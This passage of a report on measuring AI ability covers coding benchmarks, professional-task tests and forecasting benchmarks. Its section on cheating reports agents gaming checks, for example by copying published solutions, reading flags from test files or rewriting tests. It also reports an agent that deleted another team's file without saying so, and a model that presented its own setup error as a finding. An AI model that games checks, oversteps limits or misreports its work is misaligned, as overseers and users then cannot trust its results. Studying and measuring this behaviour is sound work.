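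But these rates come from different years and projects, and they depend heavily on the kind of work. Projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, for instance. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a finding that people had to revise nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests from agents by hand and concluded that the outcome alone can't show how well an agent did, because it also depends on how each project works. A 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests also found that an author's connections to the maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did.

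METR's reviewers did not know who wrote the code, which makes their verdicts better evidence than ordinary merge rates. But a decision to merge is partly a forecast of how well the code will hold up, and such forecasts may not be very good. *Merged, Not Measured* cites research on 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is weak evidence of the code's quality afterwards.

### Turning a maintainer's standards into a score

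Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin, tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe it, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the conditions that a change had to meet before they would merge it (*blockers*), along with less important signs of quality. If a change fails any blocker, its score is 0. Otherwise,

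score = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all the criteria

Some criteria are checked automatically in new ways. For example, the software runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes with or without the fix is useless. Another language model grades qualities such as readability, following the maintainer's instructions.

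One task asks the model to add a function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program prints one. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is the same either way, so no test of the program's present behaviour could have found the problem. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change failed.

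In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The versions may not be strictly comparable, but models have probably improved considerably at meeting maintainers' standards. These scores can't show whether the gap between grades from tests and grades from experts has narrowed, because FrontierCode combines both in one number.

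FrontierCode also turns a judgement into a checkable task, and developers can train models on tasks of that kind. Cognition made its SWE-2 model by giving an existing open model, Kimi K3, more reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists a score of 44.2% on FrontierCode 1.1 for Kimi K3 and 50.0% for SWE-2. The second version of the benchmark has higher standards and larger tasks, and the difference between models is much greater on it:

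| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind Opus 5.5 on the first version and more than 21 points behind on the second. It may handle large changes less well, or its training may have especially suited the first version's tasks. The scores don't show which explanation is right. A buyer who looked only at the first version's scores would have thought the two models nearly equal.

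### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if its score reflects what it is supposed to measure, such as intelligence or a personality trait. A programming benchmark has construct validity if models with higher scores are in fact better programmers.

Related benchmarks can give very different comparisons of the same two models. Cognition reports that SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks, but lost by 27.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4. At least one of these results must be a poor guide to how well the two models do such work in general. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 result is more likely to be the poor guide, because both models have nearly solved that benchmark, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

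Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for the abilities behind a large set of benchmark scores rather than comparing benchmarks in pairs. Social scientists usually do this with a *latent factor model*, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. With language models, this method mostly picks up differences in model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Scores on a grammar benchmark and a logic benchmark can rise together even if the skills have little in common, much as shoe size and vocabulary both grow with a child's age. Computer scientists often predict scores from size instead, but their method ignores measurement error and so fits the quirks of particular benchmarks.

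Kearns combined the two approaches. In simplified form, the combined model is:

ability = effect of the model's size + the model's own deviation

benchmark score = weighted sum of abilities + measurement error

Kearns fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. After accounting for complexity, it fit the data better than the ordinary latent factor model, and it no longer produced a dominant factor that merely reflected size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the method based on size.

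This is an improvement, but it can't close the gap that METR found. Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks together will give a sound estimate of an ability, as many noisy measurements do. But errors that the benchmarks share don't average out. If no benchmark rewards readable code, their scores can't show which models write it. Someone has to compare the scores with an outside standard, such as a maintainer's verdict.

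### Passing a check by cheating

Agents can also pass a check without doing the work. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that stores those lists already sorted will pass, though it can't sort any others. An agent might also rewrite the tests or look for a finished solution online. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

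Hiding the tests prevents some of these tricks but not all. In METR's first study, the agent found the developers' own solution on GitHub several times, and the researchers had to exclude those runs. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*. FrontierCode 1.1 scores such runs as zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

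In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success. It is hard to tell from such a case whether the agent ignored the other team or failed to think of it. Gray Swan's measure covers a wide range of behaviour, from tampering with the scoring to crossing a boundary.

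The ranking is not as precise as its decimals make it look. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model could be about as honest as GPT-6.2 Astra or close to the best Gemini model. The difference between the top and the bottom of the ranking is still far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but also sells private tests to AI developers.

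Cheating can account for a large part of a benchmark score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent normally has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The flag is easy to check, but a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. Some agents searched the web for published solutions or read the flag from the test system's files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating.

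Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That rate isn't directly comparable to Kouremetis's 37.1%, which is a share of successful runs, while NIST counted all runs. Audits can also miss cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

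Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. The strictest instructions Kouremetis tried listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter prompts.

A cheat can also spread after a reviewer catches it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' submissions. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

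## Whole professional tasks graded by practitioners

Most professional work has no automatic tests, so someone who knows the job has to judge whether the result is good enough. Several groups now give models whole assignments, often with messy files and incomplete instructions, and have practitioners grade the results. These assignments include unstated parts of the job, such as working out what the client needs to know.

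By the end of 2025, models matched experts on one of these tests, but on another, the best model in July 2026 did acceptable work on about one project in six.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has been testing whether language models can do its staff's jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave models some of his tasks, and the models failed every one, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

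Epoch ran a larger version in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

Epoch grades the results by hand against a *rubric*, a list of the things the work has to get right. The rubric sets the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model's score is the share of items it meets, and only a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October with an average of 65%.

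In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the newest from both companies. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch would expect from a contractor. This is an exception because the analysis has to describe a real building accurately.

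No model fully succeeded, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now leave part of that step to AI. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the rest will always make models look unready, however much of the staff's work AI has taken over.

A model that averages 82% may leave a person with more than 18% of the work, because the items it meets may be the easier ones, as Hong and colleagues warned in October. Correct chart labels don't make up for a wrong main conclusion, and someone still has to find the mistake. Hong and colleagues also said that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. But human drafts are normally revised too, and the models had no chance to respond to a colleague's comments.

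### What went wrong in the research tasks

In October, models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Open models had difficulty even with the clearly defined tasks. On research, the leading models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Hong found in November that the models also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

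Two of these weaknesses combined in a pilot experiment from the October round. GPT-6 Astra had to test some other models and set their token budget (the amount of text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If a model that could solve 70% of the problems with enough tokens had lost 22% of its runs at random, it would have scored about 55%, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt that score.

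People make this mistake too. Lawsen, replying to *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that its researchers had mistaken a length limit for a limit on reasoning. An experimenter who suspects the setup can simply raise the limit and run the test again. An agent that treats its first attempt as final won't do this, even if it could easily carry out every step.

Lunt's theory, that models can apply insights but hardly ever find new ones, predicts this reuse of existing ideas. A model that could do better would also reuse existing ideas if it settled for the first reasonable one. Epoch's grades can't show which explanation is right, and the difference affects the remedy. Asking a model for 20 ideas and discarding the familiar ones would help only if the second explanation is correct.

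The preference for their own work is more worrying, because a common way to improve a model's output is to have the model review it. A model that rates its first draft above a better human version may change little. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, found the same preference when they retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Only three had become stronger, including the finding that models acting as judges favour their own output.

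This doesn't seem to be a general preference for AI writing. One of the findings that had disappeared was that models choose abstracts written by AI over those written by people, and the newest models tended slightly the other way. A second model from another company may therefore review a draft better than the model that wrote it, although it could still miss some of the same problems.

### Equal on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

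Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The 17-point difference between them on Epoch's own work is not apparent from that index. OpenAI had introduced its model as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, offers a possible explanation. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. Such a model would do better on automatically graded benchmarks than with a human reader. This is one blogger's impression, based on his own use and other people's reports, but it fits Epoch's result well.

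Other tests rank the two models differently, though. In November, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry, released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields that include chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering. Epoch's averages also come from a small set of tasks, which numbered 11 in October. With 11 tasks, raising the score on one from 30% to 90% raises a simple average by more than 5 points. A gap of 17 points would require about three such changes, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but a different choice of tasks could easily make it smaller.

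### Three broader tests

Epoch's results describe one small employer, while OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the average task took an expert about seven hours. Other experts compared a model's deliverable (the finished document, spreadsheet or presentation) with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

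Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in OpenAI's first results, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes this as parity with industry experts and adds that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better, but that the effect on the economy remained muted.

These scores count ties as well as wins, which makes them look better than they are. If two equally good experts competed and tied in a fifth of their comparisons, each would win 40% and score 60%. A score of 70.9% is therefore less far above parity than it seems. A grader's choice also combines appearance and accuracy, which the distinction between shallow and deep work separates, so a win could come from either. In the first results, Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, including slide layout and document formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for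 accuracy.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. One project is to re-create a client's engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good, and is meant to measure how often a paying client would accept it.

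The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They represent more than 6,000 hours of human work, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. The average project therefore took more than 25 hours and paid $600.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports July 2026 scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about 5 points either way, so the rise since 2025 is too large to be explained by sampling error. All three models now have successors.

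The third test comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and spans more than 50 industries. Models scored below 25% overall and averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks, according to The College Fix's *'Far from human level'*. They had particular trouble with sustained reasoning and work that takes many steps. The newest OpenAI model mentioned in the article is GPT-5.5, so these scores are also out of date. The researchers expected AI to increasingly automate repetitive, routine work.

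An overall score like that depends heavily on how many hard tasks the designers include. If a third of the tasks were of the hardest kind, and models completed 35% of the others, the total would be about 24%. Without the hardest tasks, the same models would score 35%.

### Why the headline rates differ

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A written request and reference files | An expert prefers the model's work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
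| Remote Labor Index | A freelance project's brief and files | Evaluators judge the work at least as good as a professional's | 16.1% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Berkeley benchmark | A professional task from one of more than 50 industries | Completing the task | Below 25% (models up to GPT-5.5) |
| Epoch's own work | About the context of a new employee | Meeting every item expected of an employee | No task (best average 82% of items, Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

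GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, and both count a tie as a success. Their standards are therefore more similar than their results suggest, and most of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks.

Length explains part of the gap. Suppose a model does seven hours' worth of work acceptably 70.9% of the time, and a 25-hour project consists of about three and a half such pieces. If the pieces were independent and all had to be acceptable, the model would succeed on about 29% of projects. But GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.2, scored only 6.3% on the index, so length can't explain the whole gap. The calculation may even overstate the effect of length, because a few very long projects can raise the average length a lot.

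The medium of the work also matters. Much of the index consists of video, buildings and three-dimensional objects, while a typical GDPval task ends in a document or spreadsheet. Visual errors made up most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, and The Lowdown Blog's *Why AI isn't close to automating* (2026) attributes failure on the index mainly to agents' weak visual understanding and their lack of long-term memory, which kept them from learning from feedback. Getting the form right is most of the job in a 3D model of a ring, and it is hard. This is evidence against expecting models to be dependable whenever only form counts.

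Context can improve or worsen the result. In GDPval, the request is complete and somebody has already selected the relevant files, which removes much of the deep work before the model starts. At Epoch, the model gets the context a new employee would get, which includes more material, but it has to decide which parts matter. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that it no longer communicated well, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one.

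Most of the remaining difference comes from how success is defined. Suppose an expert marks client memos against 20 criteria. The model's memo meets 17 of them and has an excellent layout, but it leaves out a deadline. A professional's memo meets 18 and looks plain. In a blind comparison, a reader in a hurry might well choose the model's memo, which would then count as a success. Scored by the share of criteria met, the model's memo gets 85%. If every criterion has to be met, both memos fail.

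The choice of fields also affects the headline score. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. They left government and real estate out of GDPx for this reason. Their choice makes sense for tracking where expensive models will be useful first, but an average over such fields is weak evidence about office work in general.

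### Anna's condo

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a case in which the model answers the question correctly but still gives poor advice. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to sell it. She asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

US law lets a homeowner exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, usually on condition that she lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. At a federal rate of 15%, the full exclusion saves $37,500. As the sale moves later, the five-year window moves with it, and less of the time before August 2024 falls inside. If Anna had lived there continuously since before October 2021, the calculation looks like this:

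| Sale | Start of the five-year window | Time lived there within the window |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | 2 years 10 months |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | 2 years 7 months |
| August 2027 | August 2022 | 2 years |
| September 2027 | September 2022 | 1 year 11 months |

An agent's answer was correct that both of her dates are fine, but it omitted that she could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. OpenAI's Astra failed to identify this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus identified it in all five.

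Working out the deadline is shallow work because the rule is public and Anna supplied the date, but deciding to warn her about it when she hasn't asked is deep work. Whether the deadline matters depends on how likely her sale is to fall through or drag on, and that depends on the housing market and her buyer. A January closing leaves about seven months to spare, so she may never need the warning. But the warning takes one sentence, and a tax adviser would want her to have it before she turned down an offer in the hope of a better one.

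Good advice requires judging which risks are worth Anna's attention. If the agent had covered every contingency in US tax law, she might have missed the one that affected her, much as excess information obscured the point of Fable 5.1's chart.

Astra missed the deadline every time, so asking it again would have been useless, but a second opinion from Opus would have fixed the problem. Opus isn't a safe reviewer in general, though. In another case, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Opus 5.5 told them that they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge AI says this advice rested on an unverified assumption. Marital status is crucial here because US law gives divorcing spouses ways to divide such accounts without immediate tax that unmarried couples don't have.

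The full benchmark contains 50 assignments written by tax experts, with a median of 30 files each. In one assignment, a company that services industrial silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews shows work in five states, so it could owe taxes in all of them. The agent is given the log, but if it doesn't see why the log matters and accepts the company's description, it will get the wrong answer even if its calculations are perfect.

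An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of an assignment's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If every model made five attempts at each assignment, as in Anna's case, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the order is weak evidence of which model is better.

Such low pass rates don't mean that most of the work is bad. Suppose an assignment has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. To pass, it can miss at most one:

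P(pass) = 0.82^20 + 20 × 0.18 × 0.82^19 ≈ 10%

The same model would average 82% if graders reported the share of criteria met. Epoch's best average and Surge AI's best pass rate could therefore reflect work of similar quality, although the tasks are different and real errors tend to cluster. If the model met each criterion 95% of the time, its pass rate would be about 74%, so a moderate improvement in quality could look like a sudden leap on this benchmark.

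Surge AI sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, and a test that every model fails is good advertising for both. The company also chose the threshold and which cases to describe. These are reasons for caution about the headline rate, but they don't weaken the condo example, because anyone can check the deadline from the rule and the date.

### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these tests fall into four rough groups:

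| Kind | Example | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Error of form | A freelance project that arrives as a corrupt file | Open the file |
| Error of fact | Telling a couple, without checking, that they aren't legally married | Check the fact, once somebody doubts it |
| Omission | Leaving out the deadline for Anna's tax exclusion | Know what a complete answer should contain |
| Wrong priority | Filling a chart with so much detail that its point disappears | Know what the reader needs most |

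Some failures belong to more than one group. GPT-6 Astra made an error of fact when it gave the wrong cause for the cut-off runs, and an error of priority when it presented that conclusion as a key finding. It also omitted the token limit, which could have let a reader catch both errors.

Agents made many ordinary errors in early results from the Remote Labor Index. According to The Lowdown Blog, they produced poor-quality work on nearly half of the projects and left more than a third incomplete, and nearly one in five projects had basic technical problems such as corrupt files. "Poor quality" could cover anything from clumsy drawing to a misunderstood brief, but a corrupt file is a failure of form, and any client would notice an unfinished project. These early agents automated at most 2.5% of the projects, so the proportions may be very different now.

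There is some evidence that the best models' remaining failures are of a different kind. When Queen and Zou retested earlier findings, most of those that had disappeared were failures of basic ability, including miscounted letters and made-up citations. In 2023, 55% of the citations ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake, while recent models given the same prompts rarely invented any. The findings that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned preferences and judgement.

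Mollick (2026) reached a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He called the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and wrote that its uneven performance "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes the unevenness harder to describe. One person's experience with one model is limited evidence, but it is consistent with Epoch's list of weaknesses, none of which is about form.

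Omissions and wrong priorities are harder for a client to notice than a file that won't open. Anna would read two correct answers and see nothing wrong. A tax firm could add the deadline to a checklist, as FrontierCode's maintainers did with their standards for code, and a model could then check every such memo for it. But the checklist would cover only the omissions somebody had already thought of. In the silo company's case, someone would first have to suspect that the crews were leaving Alabama.

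## Judgements scored against outside facts and later events

Anyone can check a forecast against what happened, whereas an expert's grade on a tax memo depends on what the expert knows and notices. Forecasting is also deep work by definition, because a question about next year doesn't contain its answer. If models could only get the form of an answer right, we would expect them to forecast badly.

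### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts on yes-or-no questions with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Each forecast scores (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an interest rate cut an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the cut happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

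Forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they really believe. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and the second is zero only if *f* = *p*. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who honestly says 80% averages 0.16, and one who says 95% to sound decisive averages 0.1825. That difference is tiny compared with the gap on a single question, where the honest forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

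### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Many earlier tests asked models about past events and assumed that their training had ended before those events. But developers may add newer knowledge later, and a model that searches the web may find a report of the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on past questions, while expert forecasters scored 0.111 (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, which could explain such a small lead.

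*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removed this risk by using only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Every two weeks, its software releases new questions, gives teams 24 hours to answer, and scores the forecasts as events unfold. *Dataset questions* come from templates applied to long-running data series, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people have already put a probability on events such as a human landing on Mars by 2030.

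In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, answered 200 of these questions between them. The table compares their median forecasts with the best model of the time:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
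| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Models did especially badly when they had to judge two events together, such as a recession and a record high in the stock market. The best model scored 0.130 on a set that included such pairs (lower scores are better). The researchers estimated 0.076 for superforecasters, even though they combined the superforecasters' separate forecasts for each event as if the events were unrelated.

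### Near parity with expert forecasters

Models overtook the public within about a year. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. Superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, where lower is better, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, it would trail them by at least the observed margin 41% of the time. For systems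 from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a test with limited data can easily miss a small difference.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts were two years old. The company has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The newest systems and the superforecasters have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. That is only partly right, because Karger's team let them see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine-day exercise.

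A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each group's answers and calculates a score that is negative when the professionals do better and 0 when the groups are equal. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far:

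| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots' improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for their score against the professionals was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, the professionals' lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

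On short-term questions like these, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as a team of professionals, but an ordinary chatbot probably doesn't. Metaculus runs simple bots that give a model some news and a standard prompt, and only one of them reached the top 20 among bots in spring 2026.

### Data series and one-off events

Compared with people, models do better on questions with long data series. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the public on dataset questions but lost to it on market questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. On market questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still put superforecasters well ahead in April, at 80.3 against 75.8 for the best AI system. On this newer scale, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.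 By July, Cassi AI's system scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on market questions.

Claude's lower (better) raw Brier scores on market questions in the first table don't contradict this, because everyone's scores were lower on those questions. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so it is easy to score well on them. Only the comparison with people on the same kind of question is informative.

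de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, offers an explanation for the models' strength. He is a forecaster who had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people, and he now works with an AI forecasting company. He still thinks that models' judgement is generally worse, because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living. But he has come to think that forecasters often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. An AI system can look up how often similar events happened in the past for almost every part of a question. For one question, his company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

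If he is right, some deep work can be broken down into a lot of shallow work. That would be easiest where good records exist, which fits the results on dataset questions. Those results also fit the checkability theory, because developers can check past forecasts against known outcomes. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect equal success on questions with no close precedent.

ForecastBench may contain few such questions. Good Judgment pointed out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are close to dataset questions. The benchmark also lacks specialist work. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), on predicting whether company takeovers will go through, warns that mixed sets of questions ignore the data and tools specialists use, and may make models look readier for specialist work than they are.

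### Adding something to the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench can't have seen the outcomes, but they can copy other people's judgements. On the main leaderboard, they see the market's probability for each market question, so a model can score well without judging anything itself if it copies an accurate market. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

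Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, worked out what copying would score and compared it with the actual results in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 50 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also had the price | 75.6 |
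| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would have by submitting the price they were given. The basic models had no web search, so their near-random score when they weren't given the price isn't a fair measure of what a full forecasting system can do.

Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters are the two interesting exceptions, as both led the market. Dominus tested 527 entries, and neither lead is significant after correcting for that many tests. But other people had already singled out these two, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and both then beat the market significantly (*p* = 0.004 for Cassi AI and 0.017 for the superforecasters). This is moderately good evidence that an AI system can improve on a crowd's judgement about as much as human experts can, although the evidence for the humans comes from only 57 questions.

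In another test, described by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters held the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI's estimate fell below 90% for a while.

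A single decision is almost no evidence of superior judgement, though Good Judgment treats this one as such. A forecast of 100% scored 0, and one of 88% would have scored 0.0144. If there had been no cut, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible score. Their record over many decisions would be much better evidence, and Good Judgment says they have consistently beaten the market.

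### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

A forecaster predicting interest rates answers a question that someone else has chosen. Researchers also have to come up with the question and a way to answer it, and judge whether the idea is worth months of work.

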